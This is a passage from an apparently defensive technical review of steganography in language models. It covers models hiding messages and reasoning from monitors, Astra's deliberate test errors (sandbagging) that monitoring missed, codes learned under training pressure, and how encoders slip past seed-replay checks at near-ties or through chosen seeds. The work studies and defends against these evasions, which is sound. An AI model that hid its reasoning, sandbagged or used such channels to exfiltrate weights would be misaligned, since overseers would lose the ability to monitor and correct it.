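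Refusals also lower some scores. GPT-5.2 refused in about 55% of trials, and in six of its 644 trials it refused but still encoded part of the sequence. A low score may therefore reflect refusals rather than inability, and a model trying to hide something would not refuse.

Both sets of results are now dated, since OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.2 several times and Anthropic has replaced Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy can change quickly from one model to the next, as in Karpov's results, where the average rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5.

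### Measurements from the summer of 2026

In July 2026, Schulz and colleagues tested how well eight models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, could hide messages in their output. In the main tests, the models were given the code and two worked examples but no scratchpad. Several hid messages accurately and still received low suspicion scores from the monitor, GPT-5-mini. With one code, Gemini 3.5 Flash encoded 87% of the values correctly, and its average suspicion score of 1.2 was within the range for clean text. A full message held about 23 bits.

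These models therefore didn't need a private scratchpad once they had a code. The two studies used different codes, so this may reflect progress since 2025 or just easier codes.

Hidden reasoning was still much harder. With codes that work in any text, the models were either accurate or inconspicuous, but essentially never both. The exception was a puzzle whose answer lists many arbitrary trial solutions, where GPT-5.5 got the hidden task right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it answered without any written reasoning. Agents also make many arbitrary choices, such as the names of variables in a program, and Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors examine these choices closely.

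OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text.

The main evidence comes from an experiment in the system card. OpenAI gave Astra a programming job and a secret maths problem, and told it to hide the answer in its code. Astra normally needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve these problems. It solved some of them, but a monitor that could read its reasoning and actions detected the extra work every time.

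The perfect detection rate is a best case, because this monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant maths and a real defender may not know what topic to look for. Still, the experiment suggests that Astra has to do difficult reasoning in a form that another model can recognise.

Astra is better at evading a monitor by writing less. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra can solve 30.9-minute maths problems half the time without written reasoning, compared with 3.6-minute problems for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI found that Astra shortened its chain of thought just from learning that a monitor would read it. Some of its successful attacks on a planted target then contained no written reasoning.

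In another test, OpenAI asked Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought and then answered correctly. The question was trivia, which a model can answer from memory, so the description didn't need to contain a hidden message. A monitor can correctly find no hidden message in a chain of thought and still miss what the model is doing.

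Reading the model's actions as well as its reasoning helps when the actions reveal the misbehaviour. A monitor that read both caught every attack on the planted target. Reading the actions helps much less when the misbehaviour looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test on purpose and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which read everything, caught almost none from either model.

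### When odd wording misleads

Strange wording often has a harmless cause. Current models write much of their reasoning in a compressed style. For example, a GPT-5.5 chain of thought in the system card includes "Need solve. Need perhaps no analysis?" The UK AI Security Institute found more unclear phrases in Astra's reasoning than in that of earlier models. It expects that some of them, but not all, would make sense to a reader with the right context.

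Such habits can produce false alarms. Schulz and colleagues based odd words, including "overshadow" and "marinade", on words that recur in the reasoning of o3, an older OpenAI model. When they put these words at the start of clean answers, GPT-5-mini gave the answers an average score of 9.9. It might well score real o3 reasoning similarly, even if the words meant nothing. OpenAI also found that its monitor mistook some of GPT-5.6 Sol's honest work for cheating, because the reasoning contained temporary shortcuts that Sol later removed.

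A defender can test for encoded reasoning by rewriting the reasoning in plain words and checking whether the model's performance drops. Karpov cites two earlier experiments of this kind, one with Claude 3.7, and neither found encoded reasoning. A drop wouldn't prove concealment, since a paraphrase can also lose ordinary information.

The opposite mistake is to trust a text because it reads normally. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol leaked the same confidential figures. Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol used subtler hiding places. This made Astra's leaks easier to detect, although OpenAI judged that Astra was trying just as hard to hide them. A monitor's detection rate may therefore rise only because the encoder has become worse at hiding messages.

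Training against a monitor makes this mistake more likely. Skaf and colleagues penalised models for using forbidden words in their reasoning, and the models learned to encode that reasoning in other words. Schulz and colleagues rewarded a model for hiding messages and reduced the reward as the monitor's suspicion score rose. The average score fell from 2.6 to 1.1 while accuracy became nearly perfect, so the low scores were mainly evidence that the training had worked.

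Leaving the monitor out of training may not be enough to prevent this. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, yet Astra became better at controlling it during reinforcement learning. The company is still investigating why.

### Reading time, known codes and several monitors

With more reading time, a monitor can, for example, count features of the text or try out possible codes. The extra time helps most when the monitor knows which codes are likely. Tailor and colleagues showed this with 72 of Gemini's texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered five messages under the original instructions and 57 after they explained how to extract the hidden symbols. GPT-5.4-mini improved from 16 to 30, though it missed eight messages that it had recovered before. Haiku evidently failed at first mostly because it did not know the code.

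Trying many codes on a text creates false matches, especially when the hidden message is short. Suppose each code turns a text into bits, and wrong codes produce random bits. If eight bits stand for one character, 52 of the 256 possible patterns are letters, so a clean text appears to contain a letter under about one code in five. A five-letter word takes 40 bits. If there are 10,000 such words, a random 40-bit string matches one of them about once in 110 million tries. A defender could try a million codes on each text and get a false match in only about 1% of clean texts.

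This fails if the encoder encrypts the payload first, because the monitor then can't recognise the message even when it has found the right code.

Using several monitors helps if they miss different payloads. Suppose three monitors each catch half of all payloads and flag 1% of clean texts. If their errors are independent and the defender acts on any flag, together they catch 87.5% of payloads and flag about 3% of clean texts. If they all miss the same payloads, they still catch only half. In Tailor and colleagues' test of 158 texts, a reader with a different ability helped more than a second similar one. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 together could have recovered at most 20 messages, while Gemini alone recovered 157.

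None of this helps against distribution-preserving encoding, because monitors have only the text to examine, no matter how many there are or how long they take.

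## Comparing what a text tells its author and a trusted model

Anwar and colleagues propose that defenders measure whether a text helps its receiver more than it helps a trusted model that has no access to the hidden code, regardless of how the text reads. The method especially suits chains of thought, because the model that writes the text is also its receiver, and the company that runs the model can test it as often as it likes.

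### Usable information and the steganographic gap

The defender chooses a task with known answers and scores each reader by the share it gets right. Let U(X) be the best score a reader can reach from the question alone, and U(X, Z) the best score it can reach when it also sees the text Z. The usable information in the text is the difference:

I = U(X, Z) − U(X).

This quantity depends on the reader as well as the text. A page of answers in French contains no usable information for someone who reads only English. The steganographic gap compares the two readers:

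gap = I(receiver) − I(trusted model).

Dividing the gap by I(receiver) gives the normalised gap, which is 0 when both readers gain equally and 1 when only the receiver gains.

In one experiment, the receiver and the trusted model answered school maths problems with the help of written reasoning. The trusted model saw half of this reasoning in cipher. The receiver got 32.1% right from the questions alone and 90.9% with the reasoning, a gain of 58.8 percentage points. The trusted model went from 32.4% to 67.3%, a gain of 34.9 points. The gap is therefore 23.9 points and the normalised gap 0.41, so about two fifths of the benefit was available only to the receiver. Both models had to answer immediately. With time to reason, they could have solved the problems themselves, and the text would have made little difference.

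The gap is an average over many questions and texts, so it can miss rare payloads. If one text in 10,000 carries a payload that raises the receiver's score by 50 points, the average rises by 0.005 points. A random sample of traffic would not reveal such a payload, but a defender who already suspects a particular text can test it by replaying it many times.

### Enciphered reasoning and negative gaps

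In that experiment, Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, wrote reasoning for questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. The receiver read its own reasoning unchanged. The trusted model read a copy in which a program, not a model, had enciphered some of the words with Rot13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Rot13 doesn't change digits, so the researchers first had Qwen2.5-14B write all numbers as words.

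The table shows the gap in percentage points for two trusted models, one identical to the receiver and one with only 3 billion parameters.

| Share of words enciphered | GSM8K, identical model | GSM8K, smaller model | MMLU-Pro, identical model | MMLU-Pro, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −19.1 | 0.3 | −5.3 |
| 10% | 0.4 | −13.1 | 2.5 | −1.4 |
| 25% | 5.2 | −2.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 23.9 | 24.6 | 14.4 | 15.2 |
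| All | 59.2 | 58.9 | 26.3 | 26.8 |

With an identical trusted model, Rot13 encryption raises the gap from about zero to the receiver's entire gain, so the measure responds to encryption as it should. But this is weak evidence about real hidden reasoning, because the receiver never had to decode anything and Rot13 text is obvious gibberish.

The smaller model's gaps are negative because it is less accurate unaided and so gains more from the reasoning. On GSM8K it got 14.8% right unaided and 92.7% with plain reasoning, a gain of 77.9 points. The larger model got 32.3% right unaided and gained 58.8 points.

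A negative gap therefore doesn't prove that a text is clean. When a quarter of the words were in cipher, the smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K had fallen by 17 points, yet the gap was still below zero. A defender could notice that the gap had risen from −19.1 to −2.5, but only by comparing it with the gap for a sample of reasoning known to be plain, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

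A weak trusted model can also cause false alarms. If it can't follow ordinary reasoning, reading that reasoning doesn't help it, and the gap is positive even though the text contains no hidden message. Anwar and colleagues suggest repeating the test with several trusted models, since a gap that persists with the most capable ones is better evidence of a code.

### Codewords and a learned cipher

In a more realistic experiment, a model wrote coded reasoning itself. The task was to track a coin through a series of flips and identify which side was up at the end. The researchers trained three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The plain version reasoned normally, the two-word version used one codeword for heads and one for tails, and the four-word version had two codewords for each side. The prompt supplied the codewords, and training penalised the words "heads" and "tails".

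| Receiver | Trusted model | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four-word version | Plain version | 0.92 |
| Two-word version | Plain version | 0.70 |
| Four-word version | Two-word version | 0.29 |

The trusted model lacked two codewords in each of the last two pairs, but the gaps were very different. This may be partly because the reasoning also recorded whether each flip left the coin on the same side, so a reader who knew two of the codewords could have worked out the others.

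Another result confirms that the code caused the gap. The researchers trained a further model to rewrite the four-word version's reasoning so that both readers could use it, and this model learned to replace the codewords with "heads" and "tails". The plain version's gain then rose from 3.5 to 48 points, while the receiver's stayed at 51. The normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06, so other differences between the two readers can explain little of the original gap.

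The gap also narrowed as the trusted model reasoned for longer. The researchers had two ordinary Qwen models read the two-word version's reasoning and keep thinking until they had used a set number of tokens. As that number rose, the models more often worked out what the codewords meant. A gap measured with a model that reasons only briefly may therefore exaggerate how well the payload is hidden. However, the models had been told to decode any codewords, so they already expected a code.

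The trusted model must also attempt the task. In a third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher that replaced pairs of letters. It wrote programs with a hidden flaw that a secret input would trigger, and the readers had to recover that input from the reasoning. After 5,000 training examples, the fine-tuned model recovered the input 87% of the time. Ordinary GPT-4.1 recovered it 80% of the time and GPT-5, a newer model, 30%, which gave normalised gaps of 0.10 and 0.65. GPT-5 often returned an empty answer, possibly because its safety training discouraged it from processing coded text, so much of its gap may reflect refusals.

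After 6,000 examples, the normalised gap with GPT-5 reached its maximum of 1, but the fine-tuned model itself recovered the input only 24% of the time. Anwar and colleagues interpret the rising gap as growing skill at hiding, though by then the reasoning had become much less useful even to the model that wrote it. Anyone who reports a normalised gap should therefore also report the receiver's gain.

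### The right task and an openly readable cue

The comparison reveals a payload only when the payload helps with the task being tested. To show this, the researchers repeated the Rot13 experiment but left the digits unchanged. Every word was still enciphered, but the gap on GSM8K questions was only 0.7 points because the trusted model could read the calculations.

They then used the same reasoning for a different task. In half of the texts, they had inserted a sentence suggesting that the author knew it was being evaluated, and the readers had to identify those texts. The gap was now 44.8 points, almost the receiver's entire gain. A defender who had tested only the maths answers would have found no hidden information.

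An experiment with loan applications shows what the measure is designed to leave out. In the data, lenders rejected every English applicant and accepted every Welsh one, and a rule based on income and expenses predicted only 70% of decisions. The researchers trained a Qwen model to summarise each application and then decide from the summary alone. They rewarded it for writing positively about Welsh applicants and negatively about English ones, and penalised any mention of nationality.

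The trained model and an untrained copy both predicted 88% of the decisions correctly from these summaries. The summaries raised the trained model's accuracy by 11 points and the copy's by about 22, because the copy had done worse without them. The normalised gap was therefore −1. The tone conveyed a signal, but any capable reader could detect it, so the summaries were not steganographic under this definition.

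However, neither model could tell an applicant's nationality from the summary. A defender could therefore find no positive gap on either task even though the model was basing its decisions on nationality. Finding no gap shows at most that the receiver has no private advantage on the chosen task, not that the text is honest. According to the footnotes, Farquhar and colleagues, who designed the original version of this experiment, trained their model for longer and saw it switch from tone to a private code, which did produce a positive gap.

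### Text that passes every statistical test

Anwar and colleagues claim that their method can detect even distribution-preserving encoding. Cachin's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the defender has both the text and a receiver that knows the code.

They support the claim with a proof. Suppose the task is to decide whether a text carries a payload, and half of the texts do. The normalised gap then equals 1 minus the total variation distance between clean texts and texts with payloads. For a perfect encoder this distance is zero, so the trusted model can only guess while the receiver is always right, and the gap is 1.

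The proof assumes that the defender already has a receiver that recognises every payload and answers honestly. None of the experiments used a distribution-preserving encoder, so the claim has theoretical support but no direct test. In practice, it depends on four conditions:

- The defender can run the receiver.
- The defender can replay the text to both readers without causing real harm.
- The payload helps with the task that the defender has chosen.
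- The help appears during the test, not weeks later.

A tampered sampler usually fails the first condition, because the receiver is an outsider with a key. The provider could test its own model instead, but the key is in the sampler, not the model's weights, so the model would gain no more from the text than a trusted copy would, and the gap would be zero. If investigators found the key, they could often decode the messages directly without the test. Stolen weights also fail the last condition, because a small part of a weight file doesn't help anyone with a task.

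The method is more promising when one company runs both the agent that sends a message and the agent that receives it. The company can replay the message to the receiving agent and to a trusted model, but it also has to reproduce what the receiving agent would know in real use. Suppose the hidden bit means "the correct answer matches today's signal", where the signal is a yes or no that the agent sees only after deployment. An agent that can decode the bit can get the answer from it only if it also has the signal, so a test without the signal would show no gap between the agent and the trusted model. Anwar and colleagues prove that such cases exist and suggest that a model's awareness of being tested could have the same effect as the signal.

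They also prove that for any finite list of tasks, some payload helps with none of them but helps with another task. Adding tasks never makes it easier for a payload to escape detection, so a long list based on specific threats is worthwhile, but no such list can prove that a text contains nothing hidden. The method ignores harmless hidden data, such as a provider's watermark, because that data helps with none of the tasks.

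Payload size matters much less for this comparison than for statistical tests on the text. A single hidden bit can raise a receiver's score on a yes-or-no question from 50% to 100%, although it may leave almost no trace in the text. The comparison may therefore work at low payload rates, where statistical tests need far more data.

### A model that hides the benefit

An adaptive model could recognise the test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder here than in an ordinary test, because a model that completely ignored its own reasoning would look suspicious. To avoid suspicion, it has to do about as well as the trusted model. The defender can make it difficult to match that performance by keeping the trusted model's identity secret or by using several trusted models.

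This argument is convincing when all of the reasoning is in code. If the model answers as though it can't read the code, its pages of reasoning appear to help nobody. The argument is much less convincing when the payload is a small addition to useful text. The model can then answer from the readable part without using the code, and its score will match a trusted model of equal ability, whichever one is used for the comparison. GPT-6 Astra's deliberate test errors, which the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring almost always missed, suggest that this is a practical concern.

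Defenders can try to draw out a hidden ability by taking the best of several answers from the receiver or by fine-tuning it on the task. They need to do the same with the trusted model, because otherwise the extra help could itself create a gap between the two models.

### Anthropic's test with reworded reasoning

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares two versions of the reasoning instead of two readers. Its check has four steps:

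1. Researchers collect reasoning that led to correct answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning.
2. Another model rewords it while trying to keep every step.
3. The researchers take two copies of the model from before that training, and fine-tune one on the original reasoning and the other on the reworded version.
4. They compare how well the two copies solve new problems.

If the copy trained on reworded text does worse, the original wording may have contained something useful that the rewording removed. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) reports no performance loss for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and calls this some evidence that the model didn't encode hidden reasoning.

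Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a section on ruling out encoded content. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that training on reworded reasoning again caused no loss. A later Anthropic system card has a section with the same title.

The result for Opus 4.6 matters more because of a mistake in its training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the mistake, which also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos. In its report on Mythos, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, the part of training that scores the model's output. Experiments by Skaf and colleagues showed that such exposure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

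Anthropic's check has one clear advantage over the steganographic gap because the suspected model only supplies the reasoning and doesn't take the final test, so it can't hide a benefit at that stage. But both possible results are hard to interpret. If the two copies do equally well, the rewording may have left a code intact, or the copies may not have learned to use it from a limited number of examples. If the copy trained on reworded text does worse, the rewording may have removed ordinary reasoning steps or produced text that is harder to learn from.

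Anwar and colleagues tested the rewording step by fine-tuning models to encode an applicant's nationality in loan summaries. Two of the six codes used formatting, two used wording and two used content. Nationality determined the correct decision, and a model that had learned a code always decided correctly before any rewording. A reader without the code could reach only about 70% accuracy.

Rewording with instructions adapted from Anthropic's defeated only one of the six codes, and accuracy stayed between 84% and 100% for the other five. More aggressive instructions worked better against the formatting and wording codes, but accuracy for the two content codes remained at 95% and 100%. This is expected, because a rewording that preserves a text's meaning also preserves a message hidden in that meaning.

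The aggressive rewording also changed or lost facts in 16% of the summaries checked, in one case turning annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses. It reduced decoding accuracy for one of the wording codes to 38%, which is worse than guessing. Some of the signal probably survived, because a decoder that reversed its answers would have been right 62% of the time.

The steganographic gap ranged from 27 to 52 points across the six codes. The 52-point gap was partly an artefact, because the trusted model had been trained on summaries in another style. When it rewrote the summaries in its own style first, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%. The test also made a gap easier to find, since the researchers had a cooperative receiver and knew which task would reveal the code.

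Their criticism of Anthropic's check also has limits. They tested the rewording but not the training that follows it, and they used loan summaries, whereas Anthropic designed its rewording instructions for maths. A code that a model develops by itself during reinforcement learning may also be less regular than a planted one and easier to disrupt. The experiment shows that rewording can leave a code intact, but not that this happened in Claude.

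Anthropic could make its results easier to interpret by planting known codes in maths reasoning and measuring the gap before and after rewording. If the gap stayed the same, the rewording would have failed to remove the code, and equal performance by the two copies would be weak evidence about whether Claude hides its reasoning.

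## Regenerating the output from a recorded random seed

A company that runs its own model can fix the sampler's random numbers in advance. An honest server then has almost no choice about which tokens to send, and the company can check afterwards that it sent those tokens. Rinberg and colleagues propose this as a way to detect the theft of model weights. It works in four steps:

1. A trusted system chooses a seed for each request. A log outside the inference server (the machine that runs the model for users) records the prompt, the response, the seed and the version of the model.
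2. A separate verification server picks some of the logged responses at random.
3. At each position in a chosen response, it recomputes the model's probabilities and uses the seed to work out which token the sampler should have picked.
4. It compares that token with the one the inference server sent, and passes responses with suspicious mismatches to investigators.

The verification server feeds the prompt and the whole logged response through the model in one pass, which gives the probabilities at every position, given the tokens that were sent. If the server generated the response again, a single early mismatch could lead to a different sentence and change most of the later tokens. Hardware also processes text three to five times faster in one pass than when it generates text.

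Replay can detect even a perfect encoder, whose output matches the cover distribution and therefore passes any test on the text alone. In the earlier example of two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, an encoder that uses them at exactly those frequencies, but chooses between them according to its payload, matches the replayed token only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Honest servers match the replay on about 98% of tokens or more, so a dozen or so positions like this one would be enough to detect the encoder.

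### How the seed picks a token

Most current serving software, including the open-source program vLLM, uses Gumbel-max sampling, which is faster on graphics processors than adding up probabilities. The model gives each token a raw score called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. The sampler adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. Each random number is −ln(−ln u), where u is a number between 0 and 1 that the seed determines.

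Here is an example with three tokens at temperature 1.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| begin | 2.00 | 55% | 0.09 | 2.09 |
| start | 1.50 | 33% | 0.84 | 2.34 |
| open | 0.50 | 12% | −0.33 | 0.17 |

The sampler picks "start", although "begin" is more likely. Over many seeds, the sampler picks each token at a rate equal to its probability, but with this seed "start" is the only correct output.

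The totals also show how suspicious a substitution is. The total for "begin" is 0.25 below the winner's, and the total for "open" is 2.17 below. *DiFR* scores each token the server sends by this gap, so a token that matches the replay scores zero.

### Why honest servers sometimes disagree

Computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it first adds 0.4 to 0.4 and then adds the 0.8 to 100, it gets 101. Graphics processors keep more digits, but they add up millions of numbers, and the order depends on the type of processor, the software and how many other requests the server is handling.

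The resulting changes in the logits are small and usually don't change which token is chosen. In the table, "start" has the highest total by 0.25, so a change of 0.003 in a logit has no effect. If the random number for "start" had been 0.592 instead, its total would have been 2.092, only 0.002 ahead of "begin", and a rise of 0.003 in the logit of "begin" would have changed the choice. Honest mismatches therefore occur mostly when the top two totals are nearly equal.

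Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times. At about 95% of the points in the responses, every run that had reached that point continued with the same token. Nearly all the other points had two continuations. Llama 3.1 8B, run on hardware that the researchers controlled, had a single continuation at 99.8% of points.

An operator can remove much of this variation with software that always adds numbers in the same order. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this takes about 60% more computation. It works only if both servers use the same kind of hardware. Without such software, the defender has to tolerate some mismatches, and an encoder can try to hide its payload among them.

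### A ceiling on what an encoder can send

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the inference server and can rewrite any response before it leaves. An outside accomplice has a copy of the model's probabilities and may know the seed. But the attacker can't alter the log or the verification server, predict which responses the defender will check, or send data by other routes, such as the timing of replies. Every outgoing message must also answer a logged request.

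These assumptions are strong for a company whose main server has already been compromised. The argument for them is that the verification server should be much easier to protect, because it can run simple code, work slowly and have almost no connection to the outside.

The central quantity is the fixed-seed sampling likelihood, the probability that an honest server with this seed would have sent this token, given ordinary numerical noise. In the near-tie above, "begin" and "start" would each have a likelihood of roughly one half, and "open" would have a likelihood near zero. The verification server estimates the likelihood by modelling small random errors in the logits and calculating how often the token would be selected.

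Their Theorem 5.1 uses the same counting argument that limits what can pass a perplexity filter. Suppose the defender blocks any response whose average surprisal, computed from these likelihoods, exceeds t bits per token. At most 2^(nt) responses of n tokens can pass, so a random k-bit payload reaches the accomplice correctly with probability at most 2^(nt−k). If t is 0.1, a 1,000-token response delivers a random 256-bit key with probability at most 2^(−156).

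The seed makes such a low threshold possible. A perplexity filter can't predict an honest sampler's choices, so it has to allow perhaps 3 bits per token. Given the seed, most honest tokens have almost no surprisal.

The theorem also bounds the false-positive rate, but this bound is of no practical use. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it drops below 100% only when t exceeds 17 bits, and a threshold that high places no limit on the payload. The false-positive rate therefore has to be measured experimentally.

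Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from real chat conversations. Their likelihood estimate had a flaw. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four, it gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the worst possible score. They therefore added a check on each token's rank by logit and sorted tokens into three classes:

- Safe tokens have an acceptable likelihood.
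- Suspicious tokens have a low likelihood but a high rank, for example among the model's top eight choices.
- Dangerous tokens have a low likelihood and a low rank.

They then calculated the most information that any encoder could send. They counted a safe token, in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of acceptable alternatives. A suspicious token counted as 3 bits if the cut-off was eight, and a dangerous one as 16 or 17 bits, the same as a free choice from the vocabulary. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the total was less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. An encoder could generally send slightly more with smaller models, and also with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens.

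The abstract gives a false-positive rate below 0.01% for this result, while the discussion calls the rate only "minimal". An appendix has a much weaker example, in which a rate of 0.1% might leave just under 1 bit per token. That example uses the likelihood threshold without the rank check, so it doesn't contradict the abstract. The abstract's rate is per token, so at 0.01%, about 5% of honest 500-token responses would contain a flagged token. The rate also covers only tokens classed as dangerous, whereas the settings behind the main result allow up to 0.5% of tokens to be classed as suspicious.

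The claimed slowdown of more than 200 times may also mislead, because it is relative to a thief who can send any token at all. Such a thief's output would be gibberish and fail a simple perplexity filter. The ceiling of half a percent of 16 bits is 0.08 bits per token, while the perfect encoders that Pang and Bai tested on chat models managed 0.8 to 1.6. Compared with those encoders, the guaranteed slowdown is 10 to 20 times. The real slowdown may be larger, because an encoder that used every acceptable alternative would produce far too many mismatches.

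Rinberg and colleagues changed "Prevent" to "Detect" in their paper's title. The check usually happens after the response has been sent, although a provider could hold responses back and regenerate any that fail.

A provider doesn't need to check every response to find a large leak. If 1% of responses carry payloads, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. But if the provider checks only one response in 1,000, a secret that fits into a single response has a 99.9% chance of going unchecked.

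### Who knows the seed and who chooses it

An accomplice who doesn't know the seed can't tell which tokens the encoder was free to choose. In the experiments, only about 2% of tokens had more than one plausible value, usually two. Rinberg and colleagues show that if the accomplice lacks the seed and the encoder has no time to search many possible responses, the limit falls to roughly 0.02 bits per token, one bit for each free choice.

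They also propose a stricter design, in which the inference server receives the randomness for each token only after committing to the previous one. This should lower the limit further, but with their figures, the formula in Theorem 5.2 gives a much higher limit of 0.86 bits per token. The formula seems to contain a mistake. It treats the 98% of tokens that the encoder can't choose as always conveying the wrong bit, which gives a high limit because the receiver could recover most of the message by reversing every bit. But half of those tokens would convey the right bit by chance, so the receiver would get 49% of the bits wrong. The limit is then about 0.0003 bits per token, and a 256-bit key would take nearly 900,000 tokens.

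All of these limits fail if the attacker can choose the seed. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) describes how the seed can carry a message, which a receiver can recover from ordinary sampled text. Replay would detect nothing wrong, because every token would match the output for the recorded seed. An attacker who can't set the seed but can restart the generation until a suitable one comes up can send messages the same way, but more slowly.

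Rinberg and colleagues' main threat model lets outside users control the seed, which contradicts an appendix's assumption that no attacker can influence it. The scheme works only if that assumption holds. A trusted system should generate the seeds and limit retries, and customers should not be able to set seeds, even though some providers let them do so to reproduce results.

### Tests on faulty servers

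*DiFR*, by many of the same researchers, applies the replay score to servers with deliberate faults, including a wrong seed, a slightly raised temperature and quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. Replay distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It also remained effective when the researchers adjusted the faulty server's temperature until its text had the same average surprisal as honest text. After this adjustment, a test based on surprisal did little better than chance.

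None of these servers hid a message, but one fault resembled a slow encoder. At 1% of positions, the sampler picked uniformly at random from the model's 2 or 32 most likely tokens. An encoder that used those picks to carry a message would send 0.01 or 0.05 bits per token, respectively.

With Llama 3.1 8B, replay detected both versions from modest amounts of text. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score missed the top-2 version when the honest samples came from several types of hardware, because ordinary variation in those samples masked it. Scores that gave more weight to rare, large gaps detected it. Using the same hardware and software for both servers also worked, and made even the smallest faults detectable within a few thousand tokens. A real encoder that could choose its positions would be harder to detect than this fault, because the faulty sampler acted at random positions, often where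 the candidate tokens were not close to tied.

The same paper introduces a second check, which compares compressed activations from the two servers. It can detect a quantized model from two tokens, but it would not detect a tampered sampler, because an attacker could choose the text first, run it through the genuine model and hand over the resulting activations.

Replay also requires an exact copy of the sampling procedure. Some serving software skips the random draw when only one token remains after filtering, so a verifier that still makes the draw uses the wrong random numbers from then on. Many providers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Both teams suggest ways to replay speculative decoding, but neither has tested them.

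### Adding up evidence across responses

A provider that checks responses continuously has to decide when to raise an alarm. If it raises one at the first dangerous token, honest traffic will eventually trigger a false alarm. If it waits for several, it needs a rule for how many and over what period.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, solve this with an e-process, a running measure of evidence that the defender can check after every response without losing control of the false-alarm rate. They first find that between 41% and 87% of honest responses contain a mismatch, depending on the model, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence. The margin, the gap between the two highest totals in the replay, matters more. Between 10% and 40% of honest tokens mismatch at the smallest margins, but fewer than 0.1% do at the widest.

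The monitor therefore tracks seven events. The first is a response with any mismatch, and the other six are responses with a mismatch above increasingly wide margins. For each event, the defender uses trusted traffic to calculate a cautious upper bound on how often it occurs in honest responses.

The evidence for each event starts at 1. Suppose honest responses trigger an event at most 10% of the time. After each response, the monitor might multiply the evidence by 5.5 if the event occurred and by 0.5 if it didn't. If honest responses trigger the event exactly 10% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. If an encoder triggers the event in 60% of responses, the evidence roughly doubles per response over the long run.

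The monitor averages the seven measures and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5%, however long the monitor runs, just as a gambler who starts with 1 unit and plays fair games has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. Allowing another 0.5% for the chance that the upper bounds are wrong brings the total to 1%. The measure for a single event can trigger the alarm on its own if it reaches 1,400, which takes about ten responses in the example.

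The guarantee covers only traffic like the trusted sample. If users start asking for different things or the operator changes the serving software, honest responses may trigger the events more often, and the provider has to calibrate again. The trusted sample must also come from a period before any attack.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two encoders on four models. The first had no access to the seed and chose among tokens to which the model assigned about equal probability. The second had the seed and departed from the required token only at near-ties. They ran this second encoder at three levels of caution. The table shows the number of hidden bits per token and the share of runs that the monitor caught within 250 responses.

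| Model | Without the seed | With the seed, most cautious | With the seed, intermediate | With the seed, least cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.105 bits, 100% | 0.007 bits, 0% | 0.018 bits, 46% | 0.036 bits, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.159 bits, 100% | 0.010 bits, 0% | 0.024 bits, 0% | 0.046 bits, 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.183 bits, 100% | 0.010 bits, 6% | 0.026 bits, 100% | 0.047 bits, 100% |
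| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.120 bits, 100% | 0.007 bits, 0% | 0.017 bits, 0% | 0.030 bits, 0% |

The monitor detected the encoder that lacked the seed after a median of 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model. That encoder can identify two tokens with similar logits but doesn't have the random numbers that will separate them, so many of its mismatches occur at wide margins.

The encoder that had the seed often escaped detection, especially on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. A tiny numerical difference may send a token through different parts and change the logits considerably. This would explain why mismatches in honest output were more common on these models, but four models are too few to establish it.

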